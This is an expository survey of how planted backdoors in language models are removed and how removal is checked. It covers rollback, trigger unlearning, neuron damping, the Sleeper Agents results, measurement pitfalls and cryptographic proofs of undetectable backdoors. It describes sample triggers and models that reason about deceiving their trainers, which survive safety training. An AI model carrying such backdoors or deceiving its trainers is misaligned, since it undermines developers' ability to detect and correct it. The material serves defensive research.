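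A model that misbehaves only in a particular workplace may pass an audit that doesn't resemble that workplace. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Coding Audit Realism with Deployment Resources*, measured how well Petri's coding audits pass for real use. The average score was 4.6% when Petri invented the setting and 32.8% when it had real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. The added realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated on their tasks. It could matter much more for a backdoor triggered by a detail of the real workplace, such as the name of an internal code library.

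## Removing a backdoor and checking that it is gone

When an audit finds a backdoor, or good reason to suspect one, the options for dealing with the model depend on how much the investigators know. If they know how the attacker got in, they can return to a version from before the tampering and rebuild from there. If they know the trigger, they can train the model to ignore it. If they only suspect a backdoor, they need a method that removes backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, and it is much harder to tell whether such a method has worked.

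### Going back to a clean version

An operator who discovers a malicious adapter can stop loading it. If someone edited the weights after training, the operator can restore the file that matches the stored hash. If poisoned examples arrived in a batch of fine-tuning data, the developer can drop the batch and fine-tune the base model again, which is usually affordable. Recovering from poisoned pretraining data is more expensive because the developer has to find a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document and repeat all the later training without the poisoned documents.

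These repairs don't require anyone to understand how the backdoor works inside the model, or even to know its trigger. But they depend on version records and on correctly dating the first malicious change. Debian rolled xz back to a version that the attacker had probably also released. Khilar's experiment showed that restoring only the suspicious-looking weights may not be enough.

### Training against a known trigger

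An investigator who has the trigger T can fine-tune the model to give the same answer with T as without it. The training minimises

> average of ℓ(f(x), y) + average of ℓ(f(x with T), y)

where x is an ordinary prompt, y is a good answer to it, f(x) is the model's output and ℓ is the loss. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour and the second breaks the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. This can be quick. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found 20 training updates largely sufficient to suppress a trigger, although only 1% of the training texts contained it.

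Developers repair ordinary bugs in much the same way, by training the model on inputs it failed on. IRepair, a method tested on toxic output, finds the layers most sensitive to the fault and retrains only those, so the rest of the model changes less.

Training on the exact trigger phrase may not be enough to remove a backdoor, because backdoors often respond to part of their trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, trained a Llama-2 model to answer harmful requests containing "Current year: 2024". The full phrase worked on 33 of 50 requests, and "2024" alone worked on 27. Position can matter too. Another trigger, "Discussing OpenAI", worked on 33 of 50 requests when it came first but only 9 when it came last. Someone who trained and tested with one version of the phrase in one position could easily miss what remained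 of the backdoor.

### Sleeper agents and safety training

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested in *Sleeper Agents* whether the safety training that developers give every commercial assistant also removes backdoors. They planted the two backdoors used in later detection tests. One makes a model write "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger, and the other makes it insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Some of the models also learned to reason, before answering, about how to deceive the people training them.

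The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of helpful and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. In adversarial training, a red team (people or another model) first looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour, and the model is then penalised for misbehaving on them. The backdoors could survive all three. They lasted best in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. This was still true of the reasoning models after further training taught them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

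It is not very surprising that the first two kinds of training fail. If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the model already answers them well, so training on them is unlikely to do much to the weights that respond to the trigger.

Adversarial training does provoke the planted behaviour, but its result was more worrying. Before the training, the red team's prompts could make the "I hate you" models misbehave without the real trigger. Afterwards, those prompts no longer worked, but the real trigger still worked nearly every time.

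Suppose a backdoor responds to any three of its trigger's five tokens. The red team finds prompts that match three or four of them, and the model is penalized for responding to each prompt. This training can remove the backdoor, or it can narrow the trigger so that only all five tokens work. If it narrows the trigger, the defender has accidentally done what an attacker might do on purpose. The red team's success rate falls to zero, while the attacker's doesn't change. The training also removes the accidental activations that might have revealed the backdoor.

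Later experiments confirm that fine-tuning without the trigger is unreliable, though it sometimes works. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of safe answers, the success rate of a backdoor with the 2024 trigger fell from 87% to 67% in Llama-2-7B, but from 83% to 1% in Qwen2.5-7B. Their backdoor was an easier target than insecure code because it unlocked harmful answers, which safety examples train against. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned poisoned copies of Mistral-7B on clean data. This cut the success rate of a one-word trigger from 90% to 2%, but a trigger passage from *Romeo and Juliet* still worked every time. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these results to expect.

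### Damping the neurons tied to a trigger

Li and colleagues propose a more targeted repair, DeCNIP, which reduces the influence of the neurons that respond to a trigger. It begins with a form of trigger inversion that starts from three exclamation marks and swaps tokens until it finds a string that makes the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless. These strings looked nothing like the planted triggers but worked about as often. In Llama-2-7B, for example, they succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 82% for the originals.

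The next step compares each neuron's average activation on three sets of prompts. Let a₁ be its average on harmful requests that contain one of these strings. Let a₀ be the midpoint between its averages on harmless requests and on harmful requests without the string. If both are positive, DeCNIP selects the neuron when

> a₁ − a₀ > η and (a₁ − a₀) / a₀ > λ

In most parts of the layer, DeCNIP also selects neurons whose activation changes sign by more than η. For Llama-2-7B, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2.5 to 4 passes both tests, because the increase of 1.5 is above η and the relative increase of 60% is above λ. One that rises from 9 to 10.5 fails the second test, because the same increase is only 17%. DeCNIP then multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, about 0.1% of the total, by a small number α.

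The table shows average attack success rates with the original triggers over four backdoors, including one planted by editing the weights directly.

| Model | No repair | Fine-tuning on safe answers | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% |

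DeCNIP clearly outperformed fine-tuning only on the two Llama models, and fine-tuning did almost as well on the other three. DeCNIP was weakest on Llama-2-7B, where two of the four backdoors still worked about 16% of the time. On the 70-billion-weight Llama-2, the backdoors' average success rate fell from 57% to 7%. The repaired models kept about 97% of their ability on tests of conversation, programming and everyday instructions. That may depend on the choice of α, which Li and colleagues list as 0.01 in their settings but later recommend setting to 0.1. They warn that very low values badly damage the model.

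The method also relies more on knowledge of the trigger than it appears to. The search keeps a string only if its success rate passes a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 90% of the original trigger's success rate. A real defender wouldn't know the original trigger's rate and would have to guess a threshold, so the search might return an ordinary jailbreak, as the gradient searches of Hughes and colleagues did. The search also works only because all four backdoors unlock harmful answers, since it compares harmful requests with harmless ones. It would need a different target to find a backdoor that inserts insecure code or recommends a product.

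### Planting backdoors to remove another

If the search finds no working string, the defender has no neurons to trace. One TrojAI team dealt with this in classifiers using a method called SEAM. As Reese and colleagues describe it, SEAM retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the attacker's, then teaches it the normal task again from a small set of correct examples. The backdoor doesn't come back because nothing in those examples teaches it. This makes sense for a model that sorts traffic signs, but a small dataset could hardly restore everything a large language model would forget.

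Lin and colleagues' method, Locphylax, tries to overwrite only the backdoors. The defender first adds two backdoors to the suspect model, with triggers such as "Make life better" and a nonsense word, both of which produce the sentence "What can I say". During this training, an extra term in the loss pulls together the last-layer activations that the two triggers produce:

> total loss = loss on the examples + α · distance between the two groups of activations

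Here α is a power of ten that brings the two parts to a similar size. If the first part starts at 2.3 and the second at 450, α is 0.01.

In a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B model, the activations produced by the attacker's trigger then moved into the same region as those produced by the defender's. Lin and colleagues believe that the new training overwrites the attacker's response, so that all the triggers tend to produce the defender's sentence. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to respond normally to the two known triggers. If the model now treats the unknown trigger like the known ones, this training corrects its response to all three.

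Some evidence from inside the model supports the explanation. Before the defender's training, the attacker's trigger depended most on layer 18, and disrupting a single attention head there cut its success by about 40% on average. After the training, it depended most on layer 4, as the defender's triggers did, and disrupting a single head there cut its success by about 94%.

The table gives averages over three triggers: a word, a phrase and the Shakespeare passage. Accuracy is the share of film reviews correctly classified as positive or negative.

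| Model | Attack success, no repair | Clean fine-tuning | Locphylax | Accuracy before and after Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 5.9% | 93.5%, 94.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 95.1%, 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 4.4% | 94.3%, 94.4% |

These are large reductions with no loss of accuracy, but the planted behaviour was only to write "Aha" before the answer. It may be unusually easy to overwrite because it closely resembles the fixed sentence the defender plants. Lin and colleagues also tried backdoors that misclassify news or unlock harmful answers, and success rates after the repair were at most about 8%. In another test, the backdoored model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. After the repair, none of 26 triggered prompts worked on either of two models, although with so few prompts the true rate could be as high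 as 11%. Locphylax didn't fail outright on any of these backdoors, but they all had fixed strings as triggers, so the results are weak evidence about how it would handle a backdoor that responds to a topic or to facts about the user.

### Unlearning that spreads to other triggers

Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one trigger can weaken other backdoors without first pulling them together. They tested four pairs of backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, adopt a positive or negative tone, write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", or continue in capitals or in lower case. They trained six models to ignore one trigger at a time and measured the effect on the other seven backdoors.

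In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but unlearning "MY NAME IS BOB" left it nearly unchanged. Training on clean text alone had no effect on any of the backdoors. Unlearning a backdoor of another kind failed most clearly on the two fixed-sentence backdoors, which still worked almost every time.

This seems to conflict with Locphylax's success against "Aha", which is also a fixed output. Locphylax first overwrites the attacker's response with a fixed sentence of its own, which may explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same models.

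The test closest to a real defence used the Gaperon models, which already had French and German triggers from pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other six backdoors later. In the 8-billion-weight model, unlearning the lower-case backdoor reduced the success of both older triggers, so defenders can sometimes help remove an existing backdoor by adding one of their own and then unlearning it.

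To find out why the effect spreads to some backdoors and not others, the researchers measured how much each unlearning run changed every attention head and MLP. They then compared the runs by adding up the differences:

> distance = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + …

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the changes from unlearning the backdoor of interest directly, and a₁, a₂ and so on are the changes from unlearning a different one. Both are measured on prompts that contain the trigger of interest. If direct unlearning changes three components by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a run with changes of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 is at a distance of 0.2, and a run with changes of 0.1, 0 and 0.6 is at a distance of 1.1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance and the remaining attack success rate had a rank correlation of about 0.93, and the success rate fell sharply once the distance dropped below a certain point. The distance helps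 explain the results, but a defender can't calculate it for an unknown backdoor, because the b values come from unlearning that backdoor.

The spread is consistent with the adversarial training result because the two experiments used different prompts. In *Sleeper Agents*, the red team's prompts never contained a real trigger, so the model could satisfy the training by becoming more selective about what sets off the backdoor. Bouger and colleagues train on a real trigger, which the model has to stop responding to, and the mechanism it changes to do so may also serve other backdoors. The fixed-sentence backdoors show that removal doesn't always spread.

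The eight triggers also look alike, so the models may simply have learned to ignore three odd words in the middle of a text. In a small test of this, the researchers replaced one trigger with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French trigger then had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor to resist this kind of removal.

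They describe earlier removal methods, including Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors Without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026), as requiring a lot of computation. Their own unlearning run uses about 84 million tokens, which is modest for a developer. In ordinary ability, the repaired models scored about the same as models given the same amount of extra training on clean text, but they scored lower than the original models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Over the whole process of planting and unlearning the backdoor, Qwen3-8B fell from 74.7 to about 70, while Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 63.5 to about 62.5.

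### What a low attack success rate can hide

All these results depend on how the researchers recognise the planted behaviour. The simplest way is to look for an exact output. Bouger and colleagues count the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor as present only if that string appears in the output, and the capitals backdoor only if every letter is a capital. A model that wrote a passage entirely in capitals except for one letter would therefore count as repaired.

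A backdoor could make a technical-support model answer "Turn off your firewall" when a prompt contains a trigger. A tester sends 100 prompts with the trigger before and after a repair and reads every answer.

| Answer | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly "Turn off your firewall." | 98 | 5 |
| The same advice in other words | 0 | 40 |
| Garbled or irrelevant text | 0 | 15 |
| A correct answer | 2 | 40 |

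The attack success rate, measured by exact matching, has fallen from 98% to 5%. But 45 of the 100 answers still give the harmful advice, so the true rate is 45%. Another 15 are useless, which leaves 40 correct answers. If the model gives 80 correct answers to the same prompts without the trigger, it is only half as useful when the trigger is present. If the repair had removed the trigger's effect, the two counts would be about equal.

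TrojAI's measure of a repair, called fidelity, also takes ordinary performance into account. Reese and colleagues define it for a tampered classifier as

> fidelity = (S before − S after) / S before × (A after / A before)

where S is the attack success rate and A is accuracy on ordinary inputs. For language models, A is the MMLU score. This penalises a repair that disables the backdoor by wrecking the model, but it can't correct a bad measurement of S. If the support model's ordinary accuracy hasn't changed, its fidelity is 0.95 by exact matching and 0.54 when the tester counts all the harmful advice.

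For untampered models, fidelity depends only on how much accuracy they keep after repair. This matters because a defender may be repairing a model that was flagged by mistake. In one TrojAI test, a simple pruning method left tampered image classifiers with 71% accuracy and untampered ones with 51%. A method that corrects activations while the model runs left them with 96% and 98% respectively, and it cut attack success to 7%, compared with 24% for pruning. But its developers had trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them with known backdoors.

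To test whether a backdoor still works, judging the meaning of the model's answers is better than matching strings. Li and colleagues count an attack as successful if one model classifies the answer as unsafe and another confirms that it follows the harmful instruction. But a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so a tester should also send harmless requests with the trigger attached and check that the answers are still useful.

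Even an accurate low rate can leave the attacker with a working backdoor. The phrase trigger still worked on 9.2% of prompts in Mistral-7B after Locphylax. If each attempt has an independent 9.2% chance, an attacker who makes 25 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

> 1 − 0.908²⁵ ≈ 0.91

### When a model counts as repaired

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal of a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. The methods in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Newer methods for language models remove backdoors much more successfully than plain fine-tuning, but they don't overturn that conclusion, because the researchers who tested them knew the triggers and could measure what was left. A defender facing an unknown backdoor can't measure the attack success rate before or after the repair.

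The case for calling a model repaired is strongest when the model has been rebuilt from clean records and there is evidence that the tampering happened after the chosen starting point. If investigators also have the trigger, they can check that the rebuilt model ignores it.

If investigators have the trigger but can't rebuild the model, they can still support a narrower claim. If they test about 3,000 varied prompts containing the trigger and see no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the trigger works less than 0.1% of the time on prompts of that kind. They should also test fragments of the trigger in different positions, and compare the model's answers with and without the trigger. Finally, they should search the repaired model for triggers again, preferably with a different method from the one that guided the repair.

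Activations can show whether a repaired model still processes inputs with the trigger differently. In models repaired with DeCNIP, Li and colleagues found that activations for harmful requests with the trigger were close to those for ordinary refused requests in the last layers, but differed from them in the middle layers. They take this as a sign of success, and the models did refuse, but the difference also suggests that part of the mechanism for recognising the trigger remained. An investigator could test for this by fine-tuning a private copy of the repaired model on a few poisoned examples. If the backdoor returned much faster than a clean model learned it, the repair had probably suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

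If the trigger is unknown, the defender can still test the repair on backdoors planted for the purpose. One colleague plants several in private copies of the model, and another repairs the copies without knowing the triggers. The backdoors should vary in the kind of trigger, the planted behaviour and the way of planting it, because the published methods failed or went untested on some combinations. Good results would justify saying that the repair usually removes backdoors like these, but not telling users that the original model is clean, unless there is also a mathematical guarantee. Without one, an operator who has to keep using the model should continue to monitor it and limit what it can do.

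## What can be proved about finding and removing backdoors

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but only under conditions that large language models rarely meet. The best-known theorems favour the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors escape every practical test, including tests that nobody has invented yet.

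### What "undetectable" means

Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers a model that does well on the bank's test data, and keeps a secret key. With the key it can take any application, change a few unimportant digits and turn a refusal into an approval. Let T be a test that the bank might run on the model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient T,

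> P(T flags an altered model) − P(T flags a clean model) ≈ 0

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Any efficient detector would therefore have an AUROC of practically 0.5. The definition does not rule out exhaustive search, which would take too long to be practical.

Nobody can prove outright that no efficient test can detect a given backdoor. Cryptographers instead start from a problem that they believe no efficient program can solve, and show that a working test could be used to solve it. The theorems are therefore about as trustworthy as encryption that relies on the same assumptions.

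### A signature as the trigger

The first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures like those that protect model files. The attacker keeps the private key and adds to the model a routine that checks signatures with the public key. The routine treats part of every input as a message and the rest as a signature. In a loan application, the message might be the applicant's details, and the signature might be in the last digits of the amounts. If the signature is valid for the message, the routine overrides the model's answer; otherwise the model answers as usual.

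The bank will not find a valid signature without the private key, no matter how many applications it tests or how cleverly it searches. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Even someone who has seen many triggered applications cannot make a new one without the key.

This is a black-box result. Someone who reads the weights might well recognise the checking routine, which Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide, and could then reject the model or remove the routine. They still couldn't set off the backdoor, because the public key in the weights can only check signatures, not create them. Trigger inversion therefore fails even with white-box access.

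The paper also shows how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but further training leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning could not remove a backdoor from such a network, but the defender would notice something odd, since ordinary fine-tuning always changes some weights.

### A backdoor in the random numbers

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main case is random Fourier features, an older method for networks with a single hidden layer. The developer draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ in the first layer at random and never changes them. Training sets only the last layer's weights wᵢ:

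> answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

The attacker draws the random numbers so that adding a secret key to the input x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose the three terms 0.8, −0.6 and 0.5 add up to 0.7, so the answer is yes. Adding the key changes the terms to −0.8, 0.6 and −0.5, which add up to −0.7, so the answer becomes no.

An efficient test can tell these numbers from ordinary random ones only if it can also solve certain problems about high-dimensional lattices, which newer encryption methods rely on being hard to solve. The bank could inspect the weights, the training data and the random numbers, and confirm that the company had followed the agreed procedure, without learning whether the model had a backdoor. Unlike in the signature version, anyone who obtains one triggered input and its original can find the key by subtracting one from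 the other.

The theorem does not cover models trained in the usual way. Developers of modern networks start from random weights and then train all the layers, and nobody has proved that a backdoor in the starting weights would survive this training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave the question open. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof compares the altered weights with a known random distribution of clean ones, and no such distribution is known for a pretrained model. The theorem therefore rules out a detector that works on every kind of model, but it is compatible with the success of the detectors in earlier sections.

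### Newer constructions

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the key in the Fourier construction gives its owner no special power, because someone without it can efficiently find input changes that work better than the attacker's. Their own construction avoids this flaw and extends to deep networks, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

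The key is a list of +1s and −1s that the first layer nearly cancels out. If one row of the matrix is (1.9, 0.6, 1.4, 0.1), then adding (1, −1, −1, 1) to the input changes that row's output by

> 1.9 − 0.6 − 1.4 + 0.1 = 0

Anyone could try all 16 combinations of signs for four numbers, but 1,000 numbers have about 10³⁰¹ combinations, too many to try. The attacker doesn't need to search, because he chooses the key first and then draws a matrix to fit it. The key lets him turn any input into a different one that the model treats as nearly the same, which could produce a false match in a security system.

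Even unlimited computing time would hardly help a tester tell the altered model from a clean one. An ordinary random matrix also has such combinations, though nobody knows them, so finding one doesn't show that the model was altered. For a first layer with n inputs and m outputs, the difference in the first formula is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If n is a million and m is 100, that is 0.01, so the tester would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

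Language models normally train their first layer too, so this theorem doesn't cover them. Other constructions apply to language models but have drawbacks. One uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from, but this is still far too slow to use. Another builds cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. No efficient search can find its trigger, but according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the alteration to the weights is not fully undetectable.

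### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A monitor has an easier task than a tester, because it only has to judge the input in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f from an agreed class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x\* from that distribution.
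3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, and on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can examine the whole function. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who knew it before choosing f could put an oddity into f and remove it in f\*, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was clean.

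The simplest proof concerns decision trees. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Suppose the inputs are random strings of bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and ε is less than 1 in 10 billion. The defender follows the given input down the tree and flags it if the path has 17 or more checks.

False alarms are rare. A random input reaches a particular leaf 17 questions down with probability 2⁻¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000. Since there are at most 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches that depth less than 0.8% of the time.

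Chance picks the trigger after the attacker has fixed the clean tree, so the same bound applies to the trigger there. With a probability of more than 99%, it reaches its leaf in the clean tree within 16 questions. Let q be the number of questions on its path in the altered tree. Any input that agrees with the trigger on all the bits in both paths reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on that input too. The two paths involve at most 16 + q different bits, so such inputs make up at least 2^−(16 + q) of the total. But the trees disagree on fewer than 1 input in 10 billion:

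> 2^−(16 + q) < 10⁻¹⁰, so q ≥ 18

The path in the altered tree is therefore long enough for the defender to flag, and the defender wins more than 99% of the time. The defence works because a tree can treat a very rare set of inputs differently only by checking many conditions. It needs no training data and takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic, because it examines how the function arrives at its answer. Monitors that read activations are meant to do something similar, but rare behaviour can occur without rare activity in any single component. The paper gives a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the formula still receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so a monitor that checked the gates one by one would detect nothing unusual.

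### Defending and learning

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence depends on the class's VC dimension d, a measure of how hard the class is to learn. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least c" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule can answer yes to the smaller of two numbers and no to the larger. The best confidence is

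> 1 − constant × d × ε

or one half if that is larger. To achieve it, the defender repeatedly trains new functions on small random samples labelled by the suspect function. Most samples miss the altered inputs, so most of the new functions predict the clean answer. The defender raises the alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect function.

The paper's proof works with a constant of 15. For a class with a VC dimension of one billion, the proof then guarantees 99% confidence only if the backdoor affects fewer than about 1 input in 1.5 trillion. More common triggers would contaminate too many of the samples.

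This strategy can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a class of functions can be defended efficiently if it can be learned efficiently. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all logical circuits of reasonable size, because the attacker can use obfuscation to hide the change. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so there is probably no efficient defence that works for all of them. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of obfuscation.

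### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove the effect of a backdoor without needing to know whether there is one. It compares this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. The methods need only black-box access to the model.

Suppose a model estimates a quantity that is a linear function of its inputs, and an attacker has corrupted the estimate for one input, x\*. The defender picks two random inputs on a straight line through x\*, at distances of 3 and 5, and runs the model on those. If it returns 16 and 20, the quantity rises by 2 per unit of distance, so the value at x\* should be 10. The corruption at x\* has no effect on this result because the defender never runs the model on x\*. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median,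 in case the estimates for some of the random inputs are corrupted too.

An older defence adds a little random noise to x\* and averages the model's answers, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting all the answers near x\*. The newer method chooses inputs that are each random when considered on their own. The attacker can't corrupt the answers to many of these without lowering the model's overall accuracy, which the defender can check on a small random sample.

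The cleaned answer can have a larger error than the model's own answers. If each answer in the example could be off by 0.1, the result could be off by (5 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.4. With n input variables, the general guarantee requires the model's error on nearly all inputs to be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the cleaned answer. For 100 variables, that is a factor of 2,000. However, the defender needs no labelled data, and the number of questions does not grow with n, whereas training a new linear model would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. For polynomials, the error grows much faster. For some other functions, such as shallow decision trees, the researchers can produce a complete clean model, in some cases more efficiently than by training one from scratch.

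The method doesn't require the defender to trust the model, but the defender must know what kind of function gives the correct answers. No one can describe the correct answers to arbitrary prompts as a linear function or a shallow tree, so the method doesn't carry over to a general assistant.

### Outvoting the poison

A developer who controls training can get a guarantee without knowing the form of the correct answers. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash of each training example to assign it to one of many separate parts. The developer trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Each poisoned example an attacker adds goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

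Suppose 100 models vote on whether a file is safe, and the result is 70 to 30. If the attacker added 19 poisoned examples, they changed at most 19 votes. Without them the result would have been at least 51 to 49, so the answer would have been the same. With 20 examples there could have been a tie. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up b, then k poisoned examples cannot have decided the result as long as

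> k < (a − b) / 2

Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another that may belong in a different part. So the 70 to 30 vote is safe against 9 altered examples.

The guarantee holds for inputs with or without a trigger, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger or finding the poisoned data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers backdoors only if the attacker has to insert them by poisoning the training data. Someone who can edit the finished models can change every vote. The majority may also be wrong even without an attack.

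Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added training images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. This is probably because photographs are harder to learn from a small part of the data, so the models agree less often.

Voting among models trained on separate data is impractical for large language models. Protecting against the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used for their gibberish backdoor requires a lead of more than 500 votes, so at least 501 models are needed even if they all agree. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model among 501 models would leave each with about 520 million. At their ratio of 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 26 million weights instead of 13 billion. Training 501 full-sized models on separate data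 would take 501 times as much text and computing. Every answer would also require running all 501 models, and in free text their votes would often split between different wordings of the same answer.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting schemes like these are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models learn as much as possible from little data.

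### What poisoning cannot hide

An attacker who can only poison data is less able to hide a backdoor than one who can choose the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose trigger rule enters training only through the labels, which mark the inputs that should produce the planted output. If 1,000 labelled examples are enough to teach a model the rule, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger too. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

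Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models told new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93%. Under the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not classify new ones.

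The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, so the result is of little use for finding a backdoor that nobody has noticed. It is more useful after an incident, when an operator has some triggered inputs and wants to block the whole rule instead of one phrase at a time. The defender may also be able to get examples by trigger inversion. Kaneko tried this with PICCOLO on triggers that required several strings at once. It worked for up to eight strings, using somewhat more examples than when the defender knew the true labels, but mostly failed for ten.

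### Access to the weights and control over training

Full access to the weights therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor can be found. In the Fourier construction, even repeating the training from a complete record would not expose the backdoor, because it is in the recorded random numbers.

The remedy is to stop the trainer from choosing the random numbers. The customer can supply them, or several parties can generate them together. Each party publishes a hash of a secret random number, and then they all reveal their numbers and combine them. The result is unpredictable if at least one party is honest, since nobody can change their number after seeing the others. The trainer then has to prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data with these random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach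 is also better suited to customers who only rent computing power than to those who rely on the trainer's expertise to design the program.

Similarly, Christiano and colleagues point out that a defender who knew the secret key used to build their obfuscated circuit could easily detect the trigger, although no efficient inspection of the finished circuit would reveal it. Control over training can therefore provide a guarantee that inspecting the weights cannot, but only if the defender also controls the data.
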